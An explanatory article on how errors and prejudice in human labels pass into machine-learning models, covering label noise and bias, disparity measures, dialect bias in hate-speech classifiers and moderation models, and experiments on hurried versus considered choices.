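# Does improving human judgement make machine learning less biased?

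## What does it mean to train a machine on human judgements?

Machine learning builds a computer program from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Banks use such programs to help decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and social media companies to find abusive posts. Many of the examples contain somebody's judgement, such as a moderator's decision that a post is abusive or a manager's high score for an employee. Prejudice or carelessness in those judgements can pass into the program, so an obvious way to make machine learning fairer is to improve the judgements. Whether that works depends on where the judgements came from, what is wrong with them and what "improve" means.

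People train computers with examples partly because they cannot state the rules behind their own judgements. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning that people recognise objects in a scene without effort but cannot write out how they do it. Engineers therefore show the computer many pictures that people have already marked "cat" or "dog".

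Each training example has features, which are the input facts, and a label, which is the answer attached to them. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a house's features are its three bedrooms, two bathrooms and age of 15 years, and its label is its price, $345,000. During training, the program, called a model, produces a guess from the features. The training software measures how far the guess is from the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap, and repeats this over all the examples. The finished model can then produce answers for cases without labels. These answers are usually called predictions, even when they have nothing to do with the future, such as whether an account belongs to a bot. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so a model that reproduces a wrong label is scored as a success.

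### Where labels come from

Some labels are judgements that people, called annotators, make specifically to train or test a model. The process described in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) is fairly typical. Two annotators with written guidelines independently labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample, they disagreed about 31 posts, settled 21 through discussion, and left the other 10 to a third annotator. They disagreed 163 times on a subset of moderated posts and never on a subset of safe posts. Most of the disagreements concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content.

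Other labels are past decisions or actions that people took for their own reasons and someone later collected. A company that wants to predict who will be a good employee may use old performance reviews, and a search engine may treat a click as a sign that a result was relevant. Both kinds of label are unreliable. A user may click the first link only because it comes first. The decision researcher Olivier Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance. The manager who wrote the review had no annotation guidelines and will probably never get to judge the case again.

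A label can also be an observed outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, a defendant appeared in court, or a student graduated within six years. Human decisions still determine which outcomes are observed, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Similarly, courts never learn whether a defendant held in jail would have skipped the trial if released. The recorded outcome may also be a proxy label, a quantity used in place of the thing one wants to predict. Courts have no complete record of who committed a crime, as they do of who failed to appear, so builders of risk scores use arrests instead. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that discriminatory policing distorts arrest records even if every judge is fair.

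These differences limit what better judgement can do. Training this year's annotators can change this year's assessments but not a bail decision from a decade ago. Better decisions affect outcome labels mainly by changing which outcomes are observed.

### Noise, bias and disparity

Suppose several judges sentence people for the same crime, and some give a month while others give seven years. That is noise. If the judges all give sentences that are too long for one type of crime, that is bias, and a court system can easily have both. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defined bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability, and gave the equation that connects them:

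mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right rating for the rudeness of a post is 4 out of 10. If three annotators answer 2, 4 and 6, their ratings are noisy but average to 4. If all three answer 6, they agree perfectly, but their average is 2 too high. Averaging more independent opinions helps in the first case, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but not in the second, where all the errors are in the same direction.

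Label noise is error in training labels that has no consistent direction. Label bias is error that leans one way, and more for some groups than for others. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) discusses the outlines that annotators draw around objects in images, such as marks on the skin. Where the contrast is poor, as it can be for particular skin tones, annotators often compensate by drawing the boundary too tight or too wide, so the error varies with the patient's skin colour. The distinction matters because label noise harms models much less than label bias does. Usage varies, though, and *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), which deals with mammograms, treats label bias as a systematic kind of label noise.

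Outside statistics, people who call an algorithm biased usually mean that it treats groups differently. The clearer word for this is disparity, a measured difference between groups in a system's decisions or errors. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use Amazon to illustrate the difference between statistical bias and disparity. If the company's estimates of delivery times were always a few hours too early, that would be statistical bias and would involve no social group. A 2016 investigation found that Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in some neighbourhoods, and that in many US cities the share of Black residents who lived in one of them was less than half the share of white residents who did. That is a disparity, whatever the designers intended. Whether it is also discrimination depends on whether it is justified and whom it harms.

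Two measures of disparity are common. The selection rate is the share of a group's cases that a system picks out. The false positive rate is the share of actually negative cases, such as posts that break no rule, that the system marks positive. In an invented example, a filter runs over 1,000 social media posts, half by authors in group A and half by authors in group B. We assume for now that everyone agrees which posts are abusive.

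| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 500 | 500 |
| Abusive posts | 100 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 400 | 400 |
| Abusive posts the filter removes | 90 | 90 |
| Acceptable posts the filter removes | 20 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 110 of 500 = 22% | 150 of 500 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 400 = 5% | 60 of 400 = 15% |

The filter catches abuse equally well in both groups, but an author in group B who writes something acceptable is three times as likely to lose the post as one in group A. The selection rates also differ, although that alone would not prove a mistake. If group B had written 200 abusive posts, a perfect filter would have removed 40% of group B's posts and 20% of group A's, with no false positives. Anyone can compute a selection rate by counting removals, but computing a false positive rate requires someone, usually another annotator, to judge which posts were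 acceptable.

### Labelling, design and review

Human judgement enters most visibly through labelling, but it enters earlier through design, when somebody decides what the system should predict, from which data, and what should follow from the result. "Creditworthiness", for instance, is a concept that lenders constructed to decide whom to lend to, rather than an inherent property of people. Design also includes choosing a cut-off. A typical filter gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and, as Google's glossary stresses, a human chooses the score above which the filter acts. With a cut-off of 0.8, a post that scores 0.9 is removed and one that scores 0.7 stays up. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 removes both, even though no label has changed.

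Human oversight means that a person reviews a model's output and can change or reject it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two common arrangements: the software shows its prediction to a person who makes the final decision, or a procedure divides the cases between model and human. One argument for keeping a person involved is that people have information the model lacks. Stanford Engineering's *Which is more fair* gives the example of a judge who notices that a defendant's family has come to court, which no dataset records. On large platforms, software often detects content before a person does. Meta reports that AI tools, rather than user reports, detect about 95% of the hate speech it removes from Facebook and Instagram (cited in *The Gray Area*, 2026).

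Describing the process as labelling, then design, then review also simplifies it a little, because a system's results can become training data. If a model's predictions lead police to send more officers to one district, those officers make more arrests there, and the arrests may become labels for the next version of the model. A moderator's decision to uphold a removal can also end up in a training set.

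### What "better judgement" can mean

Improving human judgement can mean making it more consistent, so that a post gets the same label whoever labels it and whenever they do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how instructions affect agreement between annotators. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators who gave their personal view agreed with one another 74% of the time on average. A short definition of hate speech made no difference (73%), but detailed guidelines raised agreement to 94%.

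Improvement can also mean less prejudice, so that a post's author or dialect no longer biases its label. This is separate from consistency. Annotators could become even-handed between groups and remain erratic, and guidelines that treat a dialect as rude would produce labels that are uniform but unfair. Kahneman is more optimistic about the connection. When McKinsey Quarterly asked him whether procedures that reduce noise also reduce bias, he answered "almost certainly, yes", because they make people work through the facts separately before they form an overall impression. That is a good reason to expect those procedures to help, but it does not apply to consistency that comes from a shared rule, which will contain whatever prejudice its writers put into it.

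The last option is to change who judges, or how, without trying to improve individual judges. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the targeted group gave lower toxicity ratings than members did to content aimed at Asian people, and higher ratings to content aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Replacing one set of annotators with the other would therefore raise the ratings for some groups and lower them for others. Stanford Engineering describes a proposal by the computer scientist Jure Leskovec and his collaborators to learn from the most lenient bail judges. Because these judges release the most defendants, their cases include outcomes that can't be observed when stricter judges keep defendants in jail. To change how people judge, Sibony recommends asking which of two people is better at something instead of scoring each on an absolute scale, since comparisons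 tend to vary less between raters.

Which remedy makes sense depends on where the errors originate. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and write the tendency of annotator *i* to label item *j* correctly on occasion *t* as

Y\*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true answer, βⱼ the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ the annotator's stable habits or lack of expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ momentary slips from tiredness or distraction. Rest helps with slips, training or selecting annotators helps with stable habits, and clearer guidelines help with some of the difficult items. The team tested the model on 500 items from a language task in which four annotators each decided whether one sentence follows from another. Items varied far more than annotators did, and ambiguity raised the odds of a label departing from the consensus about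 ninefold. However, the team derived its measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves, so some link was likely from the start.

### Why people dispute the true answer

Calling a label an error assumes that a correct label exists. A photograph of a cat has one, but a comment judged for toxicity may not. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) uses the standard definition of a toxic comment as one "likely to make you leave a discussion", and people leave discussions over different things. Even so, three annotators who applied that definition to 382 posts reached substantial agreement before they discussed their differences, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Disagreement is confined to a minority of posts, but those are the posts on which a moderation system most needs guidance.

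Chew and colleagues allow for this with a second version of their model, in which each annotator has a personal truth. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never, and if both stand by their answers later, neither is mistaken by their own standard. But a prejudiced annotator who always reads one group's dialect as rude, and stands by that judgement, looks exactly the same in the data as these two.

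Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between answers from language models. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that dataset builders should preserve the disagreement and recruit annotators as pollsters recruit respondents, with quotas for different parts of the population. Röttger and colleagues think that whether to preserve disagreement depends on the dataset's purpose. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech should collect them all, while a company that must enforce a content policy needs annotators to apply that policy even if they disagree with it. On their account, the 94% agreement under detailed guidelines measures how well people applied one chosen belief. Whoever wrote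 the guidelines has to judge whether that belief was right.

The choice also affects how disparity is measured. The example of the 1,000 posts assumed that everyone agrees on which posts are abusive. Suppose instead that a second panel reviews the 60 acceptable posts that the filter removed from group B and decides that 40 of them were abusive. Group B now has 360 acceptable posts, of which the filter removed 20. Its false positive rate falls from 15% to just under 6%, against 5% for group A, although the filter's decisions have not changed. Either the first panel was too lenient with group B or the second was too harsh, and we cannot tell which from the rates.

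## How do labelling errors become bias in a model?

Even where people agree on what counts as abuse, annotators make mistakes, and a model trained on their labels learns those mistakes. The damage depends heavily on which label the mistakes favour. To see why, we can assume for now that every post has one correct label, abusive or acceptable.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

New posts rarely repeat old ones word for word, so a filter has to learn about kinds of post: how often annotators marked posts with similar words and phrasing as abusive. Take one such kind, and let *p* be the share of it that really is abusive. Annotators wrongly flag an acceptable post with probability *a* and miss an abusive one with probability *b*. The posts labelled "abusive" are then the abusive ones they caught, (1 − b)p, plus the acceptable ones they wrongly flagged, a(1 − p):

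share labelled abusive = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

With enough examples, the model's score matches this share. More training doesn't bring the score closer to p, because a score of p would fit the labels worse.

If a and b are both 0.1, the score is 0.1 + 0.8p, which is too high for harmless kinds of post and too low for abusive ones. But when p is 0.5 the score is also 0.5, so a filter with its cut-off at 0.5 makes the same decisions as one that learned from perfect labels. The errors still shrink the difference between any two kinds of post to 80% of its true size, so the model needs roughly 1.6 times as many examples to detect it (1 divided by 0.8²). They also change the filter's decisions at other cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.8, for example, it catches only posts for which p is above 0.875.

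Now suppose that annotators misread one group's way of writing, so that for this group a is 0.3 and b is 0.05. The score becomes 0.3 + 0.65p, which passes 0.5 once p reaches about 0.31. In general, a filter with its cut-off at 0.5 starts to flag posts at

p = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

If *a* rose to 0.5, this threshold would fall to zero, and the filter would remove any type of post from the group that was even occasionally abusive.

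To apply this to the earlier 1,000 posts, we need to know how well the filter can tell them apart. Suppose it can distinguish three kinds of post, and both groups wrote the same number of each kind. Annotators' error rates are 0.1 in both directions for group A, and 0.3 and 0.05 for group B.

| Kind of post | Posts per group | Truly abusive | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
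| Friendly | 300 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Borderline | 150 | 40% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Hostile | 50 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Each group still has 100 abusive posts and 400 acceptable ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter removes only the hostile posts from group A, including 10 acceptable ones, for a false positive rate of 2.5%. It removes both the hostile and the borderline posts from group B, including 100 acceptable ones, for a false positive rate of 25%. The filter serves group A badly in a different way, because it leaves up 60 of that group's abusive posts and none of group B's.

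This can happen even when the filter has no data on anyone's group, as long as the groups write differently enough for their wording to indicate which group they belong to. Without such differences, the filter would learn the average of the two columns, and borderline posts would score 0.49 and stay up for everyone.

### Why more annotators may not help

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several people, but averaging reduces only the noise. When *n* annotators make independent errors, the expected squared error of their average is

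bias² + noise² / n

With a bias of 2 points and noise of 3, one annotator has an expected squared error of 4 + 9 = 13. Averaging nine annotators reduces it to 4 + 1 = 5, but averaging more would never bring it below 4, the square of the bias.

Labels such as "abusive" usually come from a majority vote instead of an average. If each of three annotators is wrong with probability *e*, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are:

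3e²(1 − e) + e³

Majority voting makes the more common answer more dominant, whether it is right or wrong. If each annotator is wrong 30% of the time, the error rate falls to about 22% with three annotators and about 16% with five. But an individual error rate of 60% rises to about 65% with three and 68% with five.

For group B, three annotators per post would cut a from 0.3 to about 0.22 and b to less than 0.01. The filter would then start to flag posts at p = 0.37 instead of 0.31, so it would still flag the borderline ones. With five annotators, the borderline posts would score 0.497 and narrowly avoid being flagged.

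This calculation probably overstates how much voting helps, because it assumes that every acceptable post has the same 30% chance of a wrong label. Errors from misreading a dialect probably cluster on particular words. Suppose half of group B's acceptable posts contain a word that annotators misread 60% of the time, and annotators always label the other half correctly. A single annotator's average error rate is still 30%, but a majority vote of three annotators would raise it to 32%, and a vote of five would raise it to 34%.

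### How a model can beat its teachers and keep their bias

A model also averages over the thousands of decisions it learns from, so one annotator's bad afternoon has little effect on it. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg demonstrated this in 1970 with clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality test. He fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's diagnoses, and the formula usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologist it imitated. A psychologist may read the same scores differently on different days, but the formula always gives the same answer. In terms of Kahneman's equation, the formula removes most of the noise and keeps the bias, so if a psychologist habitually gives too much weight to one scale, the formula does too.

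The 1,000 posts show how awkward this can be. The annotators mislabel 175 of them and the filter gets 170 wrong, so by a small margin the filter is the better judge. It is also fairer to authors in both groups in one sense, since it wrongly removes fewer acceptable posts than the annotators would have:

| Acceptable posts wrongly marked abusive | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| By annotators | 40 of 400 = 10% | 120 of 400 = 30% |
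| By the filter | 10 of 400 = 2.5% | 100 of 400 = 25% |

An author in group B was three times as likely as one in group A to get a wrong label from the annotators, and is ten times as likely to get one from the filter. The gap between the groups barely changes, from 20 to 22.5 percentage points. Whether the filter has amplified the bias depends on whether one compares the ratios or the gaps, so claims of amplification should specify which.

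### Dialect in the Twitter datasets

The best-known evidence for this mechanism comes from a study of tweets, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). It examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled for abuse, with at least three people per tweet in the first and five in the second. Software estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. One of these dialects was African American English, which has its own rules of grammar and is common among Black Americans, though many do not use it and some other people do. The estimates for African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35), where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The label "hate speech" in the first collection showed almost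 no correlation (−0.06).

The team then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that annotators had not considered offensive, the first classifier wrongly marked as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of "white-aligned" tweets, whose vocabulary is typical of areas with many white residents. The second classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. Both classifiers were also more likely to label a toxic tweet harmless if it was white-aligned, as the filter was with group A.

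Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), working with the same data in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found the likely reason. Annotators had labelled 97% of the test tweets in African American English as toxic, so a model that flagged nearly all of them would mostly match the labels. That left only 49 harmless tweets on which to measure false positives, so the 46.3% false positive rate is a rough figure. In the second collection, the share labelled toxic was 71%.

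On a corpus of 56 million tweets from outside the two collections, the classifiers were also more than twice as likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English. The dialect software could have caused some of this disparity, but Sap and colleagues found a smaller one without using the software, in tweets by survey participants who had stated their own race. The first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by Black authors offensive.

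It is harder to say how much of the correlation comes from annotators' errors. The first collection began with a search for words from an online dictionary of hate speech. Some of those words are common in African American English, so the search itself could have linked the dialect with abuse. The best evidence that annotators also contributed is a small experiment by the same team, in which people who were told a tweet's likely dialect called fewer tweets in African American English offensive.

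Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, asked whether the problem was limited to a few datasets. They trained the same simple type of classifier on each of five datasets, then ran each classifier on random samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black Americans and 14.5 million by people who mostly used language associated with white Americans. The table gives one category from each dataset.

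| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers, about half in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

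Very different annotators produced disparities in the same direction, and the activists' labels, which were supposed to be expert, did no better than the others. In all the categories the team tested, only one classifier flagged white-aligned tweets significantly more often. The category was racism, and that classifier labelled almost no tweets as racist.

These ratios overstate the bias if the two sets of tweets differ in content as well as dialect. One reclaimed form of a racial slur appeared fifteen times as often in the Black-aligned set. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets containing this word, and most of the disparities shrank. Some reversed, and the classifier trained on the US crowdworkers' labels classified 58% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 65% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets containing a common insult for women, however, the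 last classifier in the table predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for Black-aligned tweets. Vocabulary explains part of the pattern, but probably not all of it. Nobody had checked which tweets were really abusive, so the study could not compute false positive rates.

### What annotators believe

If annotators' errors lean one way, their beliefs may be the reason. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views, including a standard scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post.

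The strongest results were for posts hostile to Black people. The higher annotators scored on the scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57) they found these posts. In the notation used above, annotators who score high on this scale have a high b for abuse aimed at Black people, meaning they often miss it.

The links with ratings of African American English were much weaker. In the first study, racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating posts in the dialect as racist, and not significantly with rating them as offensive. The second study found that conservative and traditionalist annotators rated such posts as somewhat more offensive, but White and Black annotators did not differ significantly. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so these studies give little reason to think that removing the most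 prejudiced annotators would stop a model from over-flagging African American English. Removing them might do more to improve the detection of anti-Black abuse. But the first study included only five posts in the dialect and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The same team tested whether annotators' beliefs are reflected in Perspective, a working toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more closely with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers called this part of their work a pilot.

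### The same bias in current systems

The classifiers of 2019 were small models that learned almost entirely from the labelled tweets. Platforms increasingly use large language models, which also learn from huge amounts of ordinary text, and Jigsaw is retiring Perspective. Recent tests still find similar errors, but they can't show how much of the bias came from annotators.

Some of these tests cover older systems. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely used open model, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15 respectively. Ghimire assumed that every tweet was harmless, so real differences in content could account for part of the gap. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they often treated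 the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. A Google service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. This penalises writing about a group, whoever the author is, so it is related to dialect bias but distinct from it.

Reclaimed slurs combine the two, because members of a group use them about themselves. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, collected the verdicts of eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems agreed poorly with the community majority, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is again the level expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero. One moderation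 system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though it was designed to screen requests to chatbots. The researchers told the annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually has no way to know, so some of the disagreement reflects missing context.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found a similar weakness in open models built to screen content. They tested the models on harmless English sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 41% of these, a larger version 26%, and a third model, PolyGuard, 61%. The small version also flagged 52% of reclaimed slurs. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems, but they ran their tests on public data that others can check.

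Dialect can also lead a system to miss harm. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that screen requests to image generators on 4,616 standard English prompts and versions of each in five other dialects. One filter over-flagged harmless prompts in African American English, while OpenAI's moderation model missed harmful prompts in it. An audit that counted only false positives would have made the OpenAI model look fair to speakers of the dialect.

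The cleanest comparison is in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), which tested 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 invented short messages, each written in both standard American English and African American English with the same meaning. Eighteen of the models rated the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Twenty messages, all expressing confrontation or frustration, are a narrow basis for estimating the gap on a real platform, but the design removes the main doubt about the Twitter studies, that the two sets of tweets said different things.

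Törnberg's results matter for labelling as well as moderation, because researchers and companies now use language models to label data. Polling several models, as dataset builders poll several people, would not remove the bias, because the models tend to err in the same direction. The average of all 19 would still rate the African American English versions as toxic 9 points more often.

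## Do more careful labellers produce less biased models?

Adding annotators does not remove an error they all share, but making each annotator more careful might. People rely on stereotypes more when they decide quickly, so slower decisions should contain less prejudice, and a model trained on them should learn less of it. Most experiments test only the effect on the labels, by changing how people label and comparing the results. A few also train models on the different sets of labels. In the most relevant of these, models trained on unhurried choices were less biased, although the results are less consistent than they first appear.

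### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of 42, and promised them a link to watch one of their choices. Each film came with a real review under an invented name, such as Meredith H. or Jamal F., that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a preference for films under certain names could not come from the films themselves. A reviewer counted as "own-group" if the name matched the participant's race or gender.

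About half the participants had five minutes, were warned that this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told that this was plenty, and saw a less stressful clock. The rushed group took 3.8 minutes on average, and the unhurried group took 5.7, leaving most of its extra time unused.

Participants chose 17.8% of the films with out-group reviewers. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its reviewer was from their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. The team trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, using ten inputs that included the film's rating, the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both participant and reviewer. Both models ranked films for the same people, whose choices were not in the training data.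 The model trained on rushed choices ranked films with own-group reviewers 2.7 places above the others, while the model trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place above.

The team repeated the experiment with 753 white men, which made the own group simpler to define. The table shows how strongly people and models favoured own-group films in each experiment.

| | Unhurried | Rushed | Is the difference significant? |
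|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, people's choices | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | Yes |
| First experiment, models' rankings | 1.0 places | 2.7 places | Yes |
| Second experiment, people's choices | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | No |
| Second experiment, models' rankings | 1.9 places | 3.3 places | Yes |

The last column matters because a preference can be statistically significant in one condition and not in the other even if the two conditions don't differ significantly. Agan and colleagues tested the difference directly. In the first experiment, they used a regression to estimate that hurrying increased people's preference for their own group by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the averages in the table imply.

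### Why the models were biased when the people seemed not to be

In the second experiment, people showed no significant preference for their own group in either condition, but both models' predictions did. Agan and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that random variation in people's choices can hide a small preference, and a model averages out most of that variation. They demonstrated this by simulating 1,000 clicks with a slight built-in preference. The average p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if no real one existed) was 0.03 for the clicks and 0.002 for a model's predictions of them.

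The second reason is that a ranking can turn a tiny difference in probability into several places. Suppose a model's predictions for the 42 films run evenly from 10% to 18%. Neighbouring films then differ by about 0.2 points, so an own-group name that adds 0.8 points lifts a film past about four others. If the predictions ran only from 12% to 16%, the same name would lift the film past about eight. The order of the list can then affect which films people choose. In a third experiment, 757 white men chose films under time pressure from a list ordered either randomly or by a model trained on rushed choices. The model's order increased their preference for own-group films by 3.5 points.

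However, averaging also makes chance differences look like real patterns. If the people in one training set happen to choose a few more own-group films, the model learns this as a rule and applies it to everyone. The team's significance tests measured how consistently each model favoured own-group films, but not how much the rankings would have changed with different people in the training sets. The second experiment therefore shows that these two models were biased, but it is weak evidence that hurry caused the difference between them, because the rushed participants were no more biased than the unhurried ones. It doesn't refute the first experiment either, because its margin of error includes an effect of hurry on people's choices almost as large as the one found there.

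A larger follow-up could settle the question. Agan (2025), a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, planned to recruit 3,200 white men. It would compare an unhurried setting with a five-minute limit in one half of the sample and with a one-minute limit in the other, because the team did not know how fast people have to go before their choices become automatic. Each half is large enough to detect an effect of 2.1 points, the size estimated in the first experiment, but could easily miss a smaller one. The study was due to end in December 2025, and the registry still listed no results in March 2026.

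### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by comparing two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends and presumably learns from quick reactions such as likes. People You May Know suggests new friends and presumably learns from friend requests. In a survey of 300 people, users said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

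In the US, 662 Facebook users shared their screens on video calls and rated how much they wanted to see the posts near the top of their feeds. Among posts with the same rating, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.2 places higher than those by other friends. Users' ratings hardly differed by race, so the feed favoured own-group friends more than users said they wanted. The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know among 436 of these users. They also recruited about 200 people in India, where they defined groups by religion. Own-group posts appeared 1.1 places higher in News Feed there. Own-group suggestions appeared 0.15 places higher in People You May Know, but this difference was not significant.

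The team analysed the two algorithms separately and did not test whether they differed from each other. The published standard errors allow a rough check, if we treat the estimates as independent:

| | Difference between the algorithms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| US | 1.4 places | 0.3 |
| US, weighted to match the population | 0.8 places | 0.6 |
| India | 1.0 places | 0.5 |

A difference is usually statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. Only the first row clearly meets this threshold, and the weighted US result is well below it. The weighting matters because the participants were mostly young women, and about 40% were Asian.

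Even a clear difference would have several possible explanations. News Feed ranks posts by friends, while the other algorithm ranks people the user may not know. The team also adjusted for how much users wanted to see a post in one audit, but for how familiar a person seemed in the other. News Feed may also favour close friends, who are often of the same race, for reasons unrelated to hurry. The team ruled out family ties as the explanation, since own-group posts still ranked higher when the author was not a relative. The audits fit the theory that quick reactions make algorithms more biased, but they can't distinguish it from these alternatives.

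### Inferring what people would choose with more thought

A platform cannot make billions of users slow down. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that it should instead use behaviour as a clue to what people would choose after careful thought. They imagine a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has little self-control around crisps and used to buy only small bags. The pantry correctly predicts what the owner will eat, but makes the owner worse off by filling the kitchen with large bags.

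The same problem can arise in systems that imitate experts. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet training data rarely record how long a radiologist had been working. If tiredness makes radiologists miss the same kinds of problem, a model trained on their diagnoses learns to miss them too.

A platform could estimate users' considered preferences by surveying a small sample of them about what they want to see and comparing their answers with what they clicked. It could then learn which kinds of post attract clicks that people don't endorse, and adjust the rankings for everyone. Agan and colleagues point out that the platform would not need to decide in advance which groups might suffer from bias.

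Another way is to compare quick actions with slower ones. Suppose users favour own-group posts by 6 percentage points when they click "like" and by 4 points when they comment, and that in a survey liking scores 3 for automaticity and commenting scores 2. A straight line through those points reaches zero at a score of 0, which would mean that fully considered choices show no own-group preference. If the real relationship flattens out at lower scores, some preference remains. Data on likes and comments are not enough to tell which is right, so Kleinberg and colleagues want psychologists to develop mathematical models of automatic behaviour.

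Agan and colleagues propose a simple one. They write the chance that a user clicks on a post as

P(click) = logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

Here u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if its author is from another group and 0 otherwise, and b is the bias, which is larger in fast settings. The logistic function converts any number into a probability, and 0 becomes 50%. If u is 1, a user has a 73% chance of clicking on an own-group post, and a bias of 0.4 lowers that to 65% for an equally valued out-group post. But if u is negative, meaning a click is less likely than not, the same bias makes a click on an out-group post more likely. Most people scroll past most posts, so u would usually be negative, and a working version would need a different formula.

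Researchers have successfully corrected for one human bias, the tendency of search users to favour the top results. They measured its strength by tracking people's eyes, then built ranking methods that allow for it. Correcting for prejudice is harder, because it requires some evidence of what people think on reflection. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, recommend combining clicks with survey answers rather than relying on surveys alone, since people often can't explain their own preferences. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, go further and propose algorithms that help people work out what they would choose on full reflection.

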